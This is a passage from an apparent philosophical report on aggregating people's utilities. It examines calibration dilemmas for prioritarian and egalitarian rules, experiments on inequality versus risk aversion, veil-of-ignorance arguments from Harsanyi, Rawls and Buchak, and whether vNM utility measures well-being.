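Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, argue that the bend in people's utility curves can't account for most of what we think about inequality, including the common view that it is better to help whoever has slightly less. They adapted a result about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Rabin showed that an expected-utility maximizer who turns down seemingly unattractive gambles over small sums may also have to turn down absurdly good gambles over large ones.

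Nebel and Stefánsson begin with prioritarianism, which applies a flattening curve f to each person's well-being and adds up the results. Suppose that, at every level of well-being, a prioritarian planner would rather leave two people equal than take half a unit from one and give a whole unit to the other. If both people are at 101, the step up to 102 must then add less to her score than the half-step from 100.5 to 101. Because the curve flattens, that half-step adds at most half of what the full step from 100 to 101 adds. So each unit adds less than half as much to her score as the one before it.

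The values of successive units therefore shrink at least as fast as 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, a series whose total never exceeds 2. No gain above 100 can add more than twice the value of the half-step from 99.5 to 100. A drop from 100 to 99 removes at least that much value. So the planner would not let one person drop from 100 to 99 to raise another from 100 to a million, or to any other level.

The planner in this example, who refuses a trade that gives twice what it takes, may be unusually strict. Nebel and Stefánsson also consider milder planners. Each unit can be thought of as a year of very happy life. A planner who refuses, at every level, to take 0.9 of a unit from one person to give 1 to another must also refuse to take 8 units from anyone, however much someone else would gain. If she stops refusing the small trades once people reach 100 units, there is a limit to the gains she must refuse,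 but the large refusals are still startling.

| How the planner ranks outcomes | Small trade she refuses | Large trade she must then refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian: adds up f(well-being) | One person loses 0.75 and another gains 1, starting from any equal level up to 100 | From 75 each, half the people fall to 55 and half rise to 1.67 million |
| Egalitarian: gives more weight to people lower in the ranking | One person loses 0.9 and another gains 1, for some such trade at each pair of neighboring ranks among 10,000 people | Half the people lose 2 and half gain 10²²⁹ |
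| Utilitarian: adds up utilities that flatten with money | One person loses $500 and another gains $1,000, starting from any equal wealth up to $100,000 | From $75,000 each, one person falls to $67,000 and the other rises to $17 trillion |

The egalitarian planner in the table ranks people from best-off to worst-off and weights each person's well-being by their place in the ranking. Economists call this a generalized Gini rule. For two people, the report's earlier formula, u₁ + u₂ − k|u₁ − u₂|, is a rule of this kind because it gives the worse-off person a weight of 1 + k and the better-off person a weight of 1 − k. The rule has no absurd implications with two people. At k = 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so the planner accepts a loss to the worse-off person whenever the better-off person gains more than three times what the worse-off person loses.

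In a large population, however, the reductions in weight compound. If the planner refuses the small trade at every pair of neighboring ranks, each person's weight is at most 90 per cent of that of the person just below them. Over 5,000 ranks, this leaves the better-off half with almost no weight, which explains the 229 zeros. Refusing such trades only among the worst-off tenth of 10,000 people doesn't help much, because the planner must still refuse to take 2 units from that tenth even if everyone else gains about 10⁴³ units.

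The usual Gini rule, with weights of 1, 3, 5 and so on from the top down, avoids these results by accepting small trades almost everywhere. It ranks equality above the small trade in the table only for pairs at the very top, and it would be odd for an egalitarian to care most about equality there.

Another way to extend the formula is to add up the gaps between every pair of people, multiply the sum by k and subtract the result from total well-being. Suppose that two people are at the same level and two others are 100 units above them. If a planner with this rule refuses a trade that takes 0.99 from one of the lower two and gives 1 to the other, Nebel and Stefánsson calculate that she must also keep 2,000 people at the same level when she could raise half of them by a million units by lowering each of the rest by 1 unit. They leave open whether another egalitarian rule avoids this problem.

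The last row of the table is most relevant to Mennen's explanation because it involves no equality term. If a planner dislikes small gaps in wealth only because utility flattens as wealth grows, utility must flatten so fast that trillions of dollars for one person can't outweigh a loss of $8,000 for another. Nebel and Stefánsson grant that such a fortune could do social or political damage, but they argue that the $8,000 loss itself can't plausibly harm one person more than the fortune benefits the other. So either something else, such as envy or a sense of injustice, explains our dislike of small gaps, or we should give up that dislike.

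They lean towards giving it up if utilitarianism is the right theory of distribution, and they think their results lend it some support. This helps Mennen in one respect, because the dilemmas are worse for rules with an equality term than for a plain sum of well-being. He can still claim that risk aversion might justify all the concern for equality that is justified, but not that it accounts for everything people ordinarily think about inequality, because the utility curve would have to bend far too sharply.

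### Experiments that hold risk fixed

A person may prefer an equal society only because they fear ending up at the bottom of an unequal one. An experimenter can separate that fear from a dislike of inequality by offering two options that give each person the same chances and differ only in the gap between people. The joint and split gambles in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem have this structure.

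Kroll and Davidovitz used this design in *Inequality aversion versus risk aversion* (2003) with 211 eight-year-olds, 107 from a kibbutz (an Israeli communal settlement) and 104 from the city. The children chose between two risky options that paid prizes they cared about, one of which gave more equal results. Most of the children preferred the more equal option, and the kibbutz children did not differ significantly from the city children. Risk aversion can't explain this preference, because each child's own risk was the same in both options. The children may simply have liked getting the same as their friends, a preference about other people's shares that a planner could include in the children's utilities.

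Later experiments with the same approach gave less uniform results. Davidovitz and Kroll (2004), in *On the Attitude Towards Inequality*, again kept risk constant and found support for inequality aversion only among subjects with middle incomes. Davidovitz (2008), in *Risk level and inequality preference*, let participants choose between a common gamble, which paid everyone the same amount, and an individual gamble, which did not. They preferred the individual gamble when the risk was low or medium, and the common one only when it was high. Inequality aversion is therefore distinguishable from risk aversion, but its strength may depend on how much risk is present.

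Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, measured both attitudes through choices between lotteries and between imagined societies. They reported that the median person's relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. This measure corresponds to the inequality-aversion parameter in Atkinson's measure. At 2, a planner would accept losing up to 75 cents of every dollar she moved from one person to another with half as much, and at 3 about 88 cents. So risk aversion alone can justify a good deal of redistribution. Most people were also willing to pay to live in a more equal society, beyond what their risk aversion explained. Ferrer i Carbonell and Ramos (2019) add that the more risk-averse people in that study also tended to be more inequality-averse.

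We can use the same parameter to check the money example in the table, assuming that relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. If two people each start with $100,000, a planner would refuse to take $500 from one to give the other $1,000 only if the parameter were at least about 96. With a parameter of 2.5, she would refuse only if the first person lost more than roughly $975. People's measured risk aversion is therefore strong enough to justify objecting to large income gaps, but it falls far short for small ones.

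In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) studied life satisfaction, which is closer to well-being than the money or prizes discussed so far. They recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom, with quotas for age, sex and party support, and analyzed 297 responses. Participants read descriptions of five lives that differed in work, relationships and physical fitness, and rated how satisfied each person would be on a scale from 0 to 10. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

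Participants then chose between keeping one of these lives for certain and taking a medical gamble that could make it better or worse. They also chose, as policymakers, between giving everyone the same life and adopting a policy that would leave some people better off and others worse off. The policy would affect them too, though they didn't know whether they would gain or lose. In each question, the chance of the worse result started at 1 in 2 and fell each time a participant refused the gamble or policy, to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and eventually 1 in a million.

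Excluding choices that risked death, the median tipping point for each choice between neighboring lives was between 1 in 2 and 1 in 5 for a personal gamble and between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10 for a policy. Across these choices, 79 per cent of participants were averse to personal risk and 87 per cent to inequality. For 73 per cent, inequality aversion was at least as strong as risk aversion. The two were correlated at 0.62. Neither was significantly related to political alignment, whereas Carlsson and colleagues found that left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality in income.

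Cooper and colleagues also used the answers to calculate an equally-distributed equivalent for life satisfaction in the United Kingdom, where the average was 7.45.

| How they combined participants' curves | Equivalent based on personal gambles | Equivalent based on policy choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average curve | 6.99 | 6.53 |
| Median curve | 6.80 | 5.69 |

These figures suggest that risk aversion accounts for roughly a third to a half of people's dislike of inequality. With the average curves, the one from personal gambles lowers the score by 0.46 points and the one from policy choices lowers it by 0.92, so risk aversion accounts for half of the reduction. With the median curves, it accounts for 0.65 points out of 1.76, or a little over a third. A planner who used only the curves from personal gambles would care less about unequal life satisfaction than these participants did when they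 chose policies.

The exact fractions are uncertain for several reasons. People tend to overestimate small probabilities, and when the researchers corrected for this using typical estimates, the reductions shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. That correction extrapolated far beyond the probabilities tested in earlier work. Participants answered four medical questions before the policy questions and four after, so the order may have influenced their answers. The medical and policy settings also differ in more than whether other people are affected. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious when others will bear the consequences. Someone could be cautious about gambling with other people's lives without minding inequality as such.

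*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports similar evidence from five studies with 2,508 participants, who chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely than those who did to have the assistant put the worst-off first. Neither attitudes to risk nor political preferences adequately explained the choices, and participants who didn't know their position more often gave fairness as their reason.

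### Do people mistake utility for goods?

Mennen can accept that people dislike inequality more than their risk aversion would predict. He suspected that our intuitions come from dividing up things like money, where each extra unit brings less benefit, and that we wrongly apply them to utility, which already accounts for that decline. The planner who took the square root of utilities that were themselves square roots of goods would be making this mistake if she did so by accident.

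In two studies, Greene and Baron (2001, *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*) asked subjects to judge how desirable various distributions of life expectancy or money were. As expected, subjects treated additional years or dollars as worth less to people who already had more. They treated additional utility the same way when judging distributions of utility ratings, even though the ratings already reflected the declining value of the goods. In one experiment they were also averse to risk in utility, as they were with money. Greene and Baron call this an overextension of a reasonable rule of thumb, and suggest that it may explain a classic objection to utilitarian distributions.

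Their result supports Mennen if the numbers people judged were vNM utilities. On a vNM scale, a person whose utility is 10 for one prize and 0 for another is by definition indifferent between an even chance of each and a sure prize worth 5. If she says she prefers a sure prize worth 4 to that gamble, she has either misunderstood the numbers or contradicted the choices they came from. An intuition that depends on such a mistake is weak evidence about how an AI should combine vNM utilities.

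A rating of how good an outcome would be is not necessarily a vNM utility. Someone may think a life rated 8 is better than one rated 6 by as much as the 6 is better than a 4, and still prefer a certain 6 to an even gamble between the 8 and the 4. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can likewise read a life satisfaction scale as evenly spaced without valuing each step equally, so they think public policy should reflect the bend in their participants' curves. Greene and Baron found a similar bend and interpreted it as an error. But a committed prioritarian would also produce this bend when judging distributions of well-being, so we can't tell from the pattern of answers alone whether a subject has made a mistake or holds a moral view.

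Nebel and Stefánsson consider a related way of explaining our intuitions away. We may object to tiny differences in well-being because we are used to real inequalities, which are usually large, and we may be unable to grasp the enormous gains in the other half of each dilemma. They allow that either suggestion may be partly true. But each undermines a different set of intuitions, and a person who discards both sets has very little left for deciding how much priority the worse-off should have.

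Even a perfect experiment on what people value could not, by itself, establish what is valuable. Everyone could dislike unequal well-being for its own sake and be wrong, as Mennen thinks many people are. If nobody disliked it once risk was held fixed, egalitarians could reply that people had overlooked something important. Tracing an intuition to an overextended rule of thumb removes one reason to trust it but doesn't prove it false, since a rule can give the right answer in a case it was not made for. A more informative experiment would explain to people how the utility numbers were built, show them where they might be counting the same decline twice, and then ask them again. If they still preferred the equal distribution, it would be much harder to attribute the preference to confusion, and the case against it would have to rest on moral argument.

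## Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

In 1953, two years before he published his aggregation theorem, Harsanyi proposed that we judge a society as if it were a gamble on being any one of its members. Someone who doesn't know who she will be has a selfish reason to care about the badly off, because she may be one of them. Her attitude to risk then determines how much inequality she accepts.

The argument also applies when everybody knows that Ann will get a utility of 10 and Bob nothing. Ex ante Pareto doesn't rank that outcome against one in which each gets 4. But a person with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob faces a gamble with an expected utility of 5 under the first outcome and a sure 4 under the second. If she maximizes expected utility, she prefers the unequal outcome.

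### Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain Harsanyi's argument with the same fruit they use for the aggregation theorem. It has three premises:

- There is an observer whose preferences fit expected utility.
- One prospect is at least as good as another exactly when this observer would like it at least as much, given an equal chance of taking anyone's place.
- When she takes someone's place, she takes on that person's tastes and other traits, so she ranks prospects as that person does.

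Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. The observer has an even chance of eating the apple as Ann or the strawberry as Bob. As before, the apple is as good to Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, and the strawberry is as good to Bob as an 80 per cent chance. If the observer doesn't mind whether she gets a banana as Ann or as Bob, and likewise for a coconut, the whole prospect is as good to her as a 70 per cent chance of a banana. Its social utility is therefore 0.7, the average of 0.6 and 0.8.

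The aggregation theorem gave the same answer, but only after we had chosen equal weights. Here those weights come from the observer's equal chance of being Ann or Bob, and from her judgement that bananas and coconuts matter as much to Ann as to Bob. Harsanyi assumed that everyone could make such comparisons and would agree about them.

John Rawls used a similar device, the "original position", but reached a very different rule. In it, people choose their society's institutions behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and aims. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) traces the difference to what each man allowed people to know and how he thought they should choose. Rawls held that people behind the veil could not assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy, and needed to know little more than which position was worst. He concluded that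 they should follow maximin, which means choosing the arrangement whose worst-off members do best. He applied this rule to goods such as income and opportunity, and only after everyone had adequate basic liberties.

Buchak uses two policies to compare the rules. One gives 20 per cent of people a utility of 1, 50 per cent 4, 29 per cent 6 and 1 per cent 7. The other gives everyone 4. The unequal policy has an average utility of 4.01, so Harsanyi's observer narrowly prefers it. Under maximin, the equal policy is better, however much the top 80 per cent would gain from the unequal one.

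Rawls thought people would find maximin easier to live with than adding up utilities, which can require the worst-off to give up something so that luckier people gain more. He considered that an extreme psychological demand. Buchak agrees that the worst-off have a special claim to a justification, but she thinks the better-off need one too. The better-off might easily accept losing 10 units so that others could gain 20, but they might not accept losing 2,000 so that others could gain 10.

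### Are other people like possible futures?

In the LessWrong post *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, Phil Goetz (2009) tried to reach Harsanyi's conclusion without an observer. A person who maximizes expected utility doesn't care how utility is spread over her possible futures, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good to her as a sure 5. Goetz thought combining utilities across possible futures and combining them across people were the same type of ethical decision. If the axioms of expected utility are right for futures, he argued, they are probably right for people too, and the best society is the one with the highest average utility. He said readers could either accept that conclusion or stop defining rationality as maximizing expected utility.

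He illustrated it with Betty and Veronica, who live in a nursing home and never remember who got what the day before. You have one balloon to give away each day, and Veronica likes balloons slightly more. Maximizing the average means giving it to Veronica every day. Giving it to Betty on a randomly chosen fifth of the days would lower the average.

A commenter answered that an agent could assign utility to whole histories of the world, and less to one in which Veronica gets every balloon. This agent maximizes expected utility and still values equality. Goetz's argument therefore has to assume, beyond expected utility, that the axioms hold for distributions across people.

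Another commenter, Wei Dai, said the problem was independence. Applied to people, independence means that if one distribution is better than another, it stays better when we add the same extra people to both. Someone who prefers a smaller range between the highest and lowest utilities violates this. For example, she prefers utilities of 4 and 4 to utilities of 10 and 8, because the ranges are 0 and 2. If we add a third person with 10 to each, the ranges become 6 and 2, and her preference reverses. The commenter gjm added that applying independence to people "basically amounts to assuming the controversial bit" of what Goetz wanted to prove.

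Even if we grant independence across people, Goetz can't conclude from it alone that society should rank outcomes by average utility. A planner who adds the square roots of people's utilities also satisfies independence, because anyone unaffected by a choice adds the same amount to both options' totals. But she prefers two people having 4 each to one having 10 and the other 0, even though the second option has the higher average. Goetz also needs the claim that society should average the same utilities that people use for their own gambles.

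The analogy is also open to doubt. According to one reply to Goetz, the axioms describe very different processes in the two cases and need separate defences. Only one of Ann's possible futures will happen. If she gambles and loses, she bears a loss she risked for her own possible gain, but when a planner gives Ann 10 and Bob nothing, Bob bears the loss and Ann gets the gain. Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism, and philosophers call it the separateness of persons.

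gjm also questioned the premise about individuals. Independence across possible futures, he suggested, smuggles in its conclusion in the same way, because it isn't obviously irrational to want less variation in what might happen to you. This points to the other side of Goetz's choice, giving up expected utility as the standard of rationality.

### Dislike of risk without a bent curve

Buchak takes that side. In her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, a person has utilities, probabilities and also a risk function r, which expresses how far she will trade a worse result in bad cases for a better result in good ones. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, its value is

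u(worse) + r(p)[u(better) − u(worse)]

In a gamble with two outcomes, the worse outcome counts in full because the person will get at least that much. The possible gain above it is multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of the better outcome. The function r must give 0 for no chance and 1 for certainty, and it can't fall as the chance rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance has a weight of only a quarter, and the person is what Buchak calls risk-avoidant.

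In the two-person example, the coin flip for 10 is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to each person, so both prefer the sure 4. The planner who subtracts half the gap between people also prefers the sure 4, so she no longer goes against their unanimous preference. The planner who simply adds utilities still prefers the coin flip, so she now overrules them both.

With more than two outcomes, each successive gain gets its own weight. Buchak describes a risky job with the same numbers as the unequal policy above:

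| What the job offers | Chance | Weight if r(p) = p² | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility of at least 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 more | 80% | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 2 more | 30% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1 more | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The total is about 3.1, so this person would stay in a dull job worth a sure 4, while someone who maximized expected utility would take the risk, even though both assign the same utility to every outcome. Even if the cautious person's utility rose in a straight line with money, she would still turn down some gambles with a higher average payout than the sure alternative.

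However, these numbers are no longer vNM utilities, because a person with r(p) = p² violates independence and so has no vNM utility function. Buchak therefore rejects Mennen's axiom that everyone maximizes expected utility, but his proof is still valid given that axiom.

Real people often violate independence. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the best-known case, which Maurice Allais devised in 1953, as a lottery with 100 tickets:

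| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People typically prefer B to A and C to D. But A differs from B in exactly the way C differs from D, so under expected utility, anyone who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. Suppose instead that r(p) = p² and that utility is the square root of the prize in millions. Then B is worth 1 and A about 0.99, while C is worth about 0.022 and D about 0.012, which fits the usual choices.

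That people choose this way doesn't make it rational. Buchak argues that how much someone values each outcome, and how likely she thinks it is, don't settle how she should combine them. Averaging is one way, and Buchak sees no reason to privilege it. Defenders of independence think there is a reason, since the 89 tickets on which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them.

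### From cautious choices to extra weight for the worse off

Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumptions of equal chances and common utilities behind the veil but replaces expected utility with her own theory. Its weights on better and worse possibilities become weights on better-off and worse-off people. With two people and r(p) = p², the worse-off person gets a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person 1/4. The weighted sum is half the earlier formula u₁ + u₂ − k|u₁ − u₂| with k = 0.5. Unlike maximin, it can increase when the worse-off person loses, if the better-off person gains enough.

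Reasonable people differ about risk, so Buchak needs a way to choose one risk function for everyone. She asks us to imagine an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and ease a pulled muscle a little. You might choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless you know he would take the risk. Learning that most people would take it should not change your mind, in her view, if a sizeable minority would refuse. The majority's preference can guide you in matters of taste, however. If you were buying him ice cream and learned that most people prefer chocolate, you could reasonably buy chocolate.

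She concludes that when we choose for strangers we should use the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Mogensen reports her later suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. At that ratio, the coin flip for 10 would be worth about 1.7. The function r(p) = p² has a ratio of only three to one, so it is well within the limit.

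Buchak calls the resulting view *relative prioritarianism*, because a person's priority depends on how she ranks among others. Buchak argues that any difference between what a person has and what she could have had under another arrangement needs justifying, and that the justification must be stronger for those who end up worse off. The view doesn't treat inequality as bad in itself. Buchak comes close to Mennen's explanation of why equality is good, since she derives the extra weight for the worse off from a proper attitude to risk, but her formula contains an equality term.

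Her view also accounts for the common finding that people dislike inequality more than they dislike risk to themselves. She cites research by Erik Nord in which people choosing between distributions of health counted the worst-off about five times as much as the best-off, though most were far less cautious about their own health. We should expect this gap if people may take any reasonable attitude to risk for themselves but must use the most cautious one for others. She answers the separateness of persons in the same way, since Ann may move utility between her own possible futures on terms that nobody may use to move it from Bob to Ann.

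The argument's conclusion depends on assuming caution by default. The same argument gives Harsanyi's average if people behind the veil are neutral about risk, and maximin if they are as cautious as possible. Buchak notes that using real people's typical attitudes would give extra weight to both the very worst-off and the very best-off, because people tend to overweight small chances of very bad and very good outcomes. The shoulder example makes caution plausible when we choose for one stranger, but it is less clear that we should use the same caution to weigh one stranger's loss against another's gain.

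### When the distribution is also uncertain

Buchak assumes that the planner knows how each policy will turn out. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, asks what happens when she doesn't. He agrees that a case like the two-person example is no longer a problem, but finds other cases that are. The table gives four of his gambles on a fair coin, with Ann and Bob in place of his characters. All the weights come from r(p) = p².

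| | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Value to Ann, Bob | Score on heads, tails | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| Q | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39, 29 | 29, 39 | 32 |
| R | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 26, 38 | 30 |
| S | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

One way to extend Buchak's rule is to score the distribution on each side of the coin and then apply the risk function to the scores. P comes to 32 and Q to 31.5, so the planner chooses P, even though Ann and Bob both prefer Q. The planner is avoiding a risk to the social score that neither of them faces.

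She could instead work out what each gamble is worth to each person and then apply the rank weights to those values. This respects unanimous preferences. But she then chooses R over Q, by 32 to 31.5, although Q gives the better distribution whether the coin lands heads or tails. That violates *state dominance*, the principle that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however the uncertainty resolves. Nebel imagines that she could turn over a napkin to see how the coin had landed. She would choose Q whatever she saw, so by her rule, which favors R beforehand, she should not look.

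Nebel argues that the veil supports neither method. An observer who doesn't know who she is or how the coin will land faces four equally likely possibilities, such as being Ann when the coin lands heads. She has no reason to deal with one kind of uncertainty before the other, so she would apply the risk function once to all four, which gives the last column of the table. This method fails both tests. It ranks S above R, though Ann and Bob both prefer R, and it ranks S above P, though P gives the better distribution whichever way the coin lands.

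Different weights would not help. Suppose we can give one pair of people either 32 each or 16 and 64, and the choice doesn't affect another pair. With the weights for four people, the equal division scores higher if the other two have 32 each, by 32 to 27. If they have 80 each, the unequal division scores higher, by 47 to 44. Wei Dai pointed out this dependence on unaffected people. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the other two get 32 or 80 each. One plan gives the first pair the higher-scoring division in each case, and a second plan gives them the lower-scoring one. All four people have exactly the same chances under both plans. If we add 1 unit to everyone's utility in the second plan, all four prefer it to the first, yet it still scores lower whichever way the coin lands.

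So the planner must either overrule everyone or choose a distribution that is sure to be worse. Nebel shows that every version of the rank-weighted rule faces a case like this, whether or not people maximize expected utility. Giving up expected utility removes the conflict from the original two-person example, but everyone can still object to an equality term of this kind in other cases.

It also creates a difficulty for planners with no equality term. In Mogensen's adaptation of another of Nebel's arguments, Ann gets lottery B instead of A and Bob gets lottery C instead of D, all on the same tickets. Both are better off by their own cautious standards. But on every ticket, the two receive the same pair of prizes as before, sometimes swapped between them. If the original arrangement also paid each of them an extra dollar, its distribution would certainly be better, and both would still reject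 it. Mogensen thinks that someone who respects people's attitudes to risk should give them what they want here, and therefore can't care only about how good the outcome is.

Buchak could confine her argument to distributions that are certain, but most policies have uncertain results. She also defends her rule by saying that we should be able to justify our choices to each person, and Nebel thinks it would be odd for such a defence to lead to a choice that everyone has reason to reject. He concludes that supporters of her rule and her theory of risk should not appeal to the veil, but he does not claim to have refuted either one.

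### The veil without expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, separate Harsanyi's impartiality from his theory of risk. They start with one ranking of prospects that applies to every individual, which need not satisfy independence or any other axiom of expected utility. For a fixed population, their axioms amount to three conditions. Two social gambles are equally good if each person faces the same prospect under both. Swapping people's positions makes no difference, even if they are swapped only when a coin lands heads. If everyone faces the same prospect, society ranks it as an individual would.

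These axioms determine the whole social ranking, which treats each social gamble as an equal chance of being anyone in it. Under them, three options are equally good: a coin flip that gives Ann and Bob both 10 or both nothing, a coin flip that decides which of them gets 10, and a plan that gives Ann the 10. So it doesn't matter whether the two people end up equal or whether they had equal chances. Yet if the individual ranking follows r(p) = p², each option is only as good as a sure 2.5 for both people, so giving each person a sure 4 is better. McCarthy and colleagues find that many alternatives to expected utility, including rank-weighted ones, lead to rankings of outcomes that look egalitarian.

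They also show that, given their basic axioms, fully respecting unanimous preferences is essentially equivalent to satisfying independence. A cautious risk function violates independence, which is why Nebel's observer overrules Ann and Bob.

Buchak's ranking of certain outcomes is thus compatible with the axioms of McCarthy and colleagues. They leave the individual's attitude to risk open, while Buchak sets it at the most cautious reasonable level. If the individual maximizes expected utility, the axioms yield Harsanyi's sum. With Buchak's risk function, they yield the observer's rule in the last column of Nebel's table. A planner who wants to avoid that rule's failures by using either of the other two methods has to give up one of the axioms.

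## Whether utility from gambles measures well-being

Harsanyi believed that his theorems justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, reports that Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark strongly resisted this claim. They allow that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of vNM utilities, but they deny that he connected those utilities with well-being. The dispute bears directly on Mennen's explanation of equality, because a planner who adds up vNM utilities may or may not care how well-being is distributed, depending on how vNM utility relates to well-being.

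### Sen's objection and Weymark's formal version

Sen agreed that a planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities. But he wrote in the 1970s that although these numbers help us predict choices under uncertainty, people who discuss welfare need not have them in mind. According to Mongin (1994), Sen wanted a derivation of utilitarianism that lets us formulate individual utilities independently. Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us choose policies exactly as utilitarians do while refusing to call the numbers welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen imagined the argument continuing, with a critic asking what his welfare numbers represent if they don't come from gambles. Sen's stand-in answers that they express his own views, reached by introspection, about how well off people are and how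 large the gaps between them are. Greaves, who quotes the exchange, thinks Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's objection and was right not to grasp it.

Weymark formalized the objection in 1991. A person's preferences only rank gambles, and many sets of numbers can represent the same ranking. If we square each person's utilities in the two-person example, 5 for the coin flip and 4 for the sure option become 25 and 16, and the order stays the same. The planner can also keep her ranking if she takes the square root of each person's number before adding.

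| | vNM utilities | Total | Squared utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person has 10, the other nothing | 10, 0 | 10 | 100, 0 | 100 |
| Each person has 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 25, 25 | 50 |

She considers these two outcomes equally good. This means she has no interest in equality if we use the vNM numbers, but thinks equality is worth losing half of the total if we use the squared numbers. Weymark concluded that it means nothing whether a social welfare function is a plain sum, because that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

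Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate Weymark's point from Sen's. Weymark's is that preferences don't single out the vNM numbers. Sen's is that even if we choose the vNM numbers, they may not measure the welfare that utilitarians care about. We could answer Weymark that only with the vNM numbers is a gamble's number the probability-weighted average of its prizes' numbers. If we square the numbers, the two prizes get 100 and 0, which average 50, but the coin flip gets 25. Sen could still ask why a measure of well-being has to average in this way.

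Both objections concern Mennen's explanation of why equality is good. They don't affect the theorem or his warning, which hold whatever we call the numbers.

### What the sum does to well-being

Suppose well-being has its own scale, on which one person might be at 9 and another at 1, and everyone's vNM utility depends on well-being in the same way. Besides the straight line and the square root, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a curve that steepens as well-being increases. The table compares all three, with w for well-being.

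| vNM utility | Sure level that is as good for one person as a coin flip between 9 and 1 | Equal level that is as good as one person at 9 and another at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| √w | 4 | 4 |
| w | 5 | 5 |
| w² | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The two columns match for the same reason as in the earlier example with money. If utility is √w, the planner, who has no equality term, would still let total well-being fall from 10 to 8 to make the two people equal. If utility is w, she would give up no well-being for equality. If people like to gamble with their well-being, so that utility is w², she would favor inequality and refuse to make them equal unless each got at least 6.4.

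Whether risk aversion explains the value of equality therefore depends partly on what "well-being" means. If well-being is the same thing as vNM utility, nobody can be risk-averse about it, and the sum doesn't depend on how it is distributed. Risk aversion then explains why equality in money and other goods is good, but equal well-being has no value to explain. If well-being has its own scale and people are risk-averse about it, risk aversion also explains the value of equal well-being, to the extent that people are risk-averse. Mennen's claim then applies to more kinds of equality, but his machine is no longer a classical utilitarian.

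On this second reading, a planner who respects ex ante Pareto and follows expected utility theory must be exactly as averse to inequality in well-being as people are to risk in it. Suppose two people each have utility √w, where w is well-being, and a planner adds up their well-being. She must choose between a sure 4.5 for each person and a coin flip that puts both at 9 or both at 1. Total expected well-being is 9 for the sure option and 10 for the coin flip, so she takes the coin flip. Both people prefer the sure 4.5, which gives each of them a utility of about 2.12 instead of an expected 2. An AI with no equality term can therefore also overrule everyone it serves, if it adds up well-being and they are averse to risk in it.

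### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Harsanyi's sum amounts to a sum of well-being if vNM utility rises linearly with well-being. The philosopher John Broome identified a principle that would guarantee this, *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, which he traced to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. It holds that one option is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. If it is true, expected well-being and expected vNM utility both rank gambles correctly, so the two scales can differ only in their zero and unit.

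We can test the hypothesis on Ann, who is cautious and has utility √w, and Bob, who is bold and has utility w². Both face the same three options.

| | Expected well-being | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 6 | 6 | 2.45 | 36 |
| Coin flip between 10 and 0 | 5 | 1.58 | 50 |
| Sure 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

According to the hypothesis, the coin flip is second best for both of them. Ann ranks it last and Bob ranks it first.

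A defender of Bernoulli's hypothesis can say that Ann is too timid and Bob too reckless, so both are mistaken about their own interests. The theorem allows this if its premises concern what is better for each person, as Greaves takes them to, rather than what each person prefers, as Harsanyi and most commentators do. But Mennen's warning depends on preferences. If a machine chooses only by what is better for people, and the hypothesis is true, it will choose the coin flip over a sure 4 for a whole group of people like Ann, and all of them will object.

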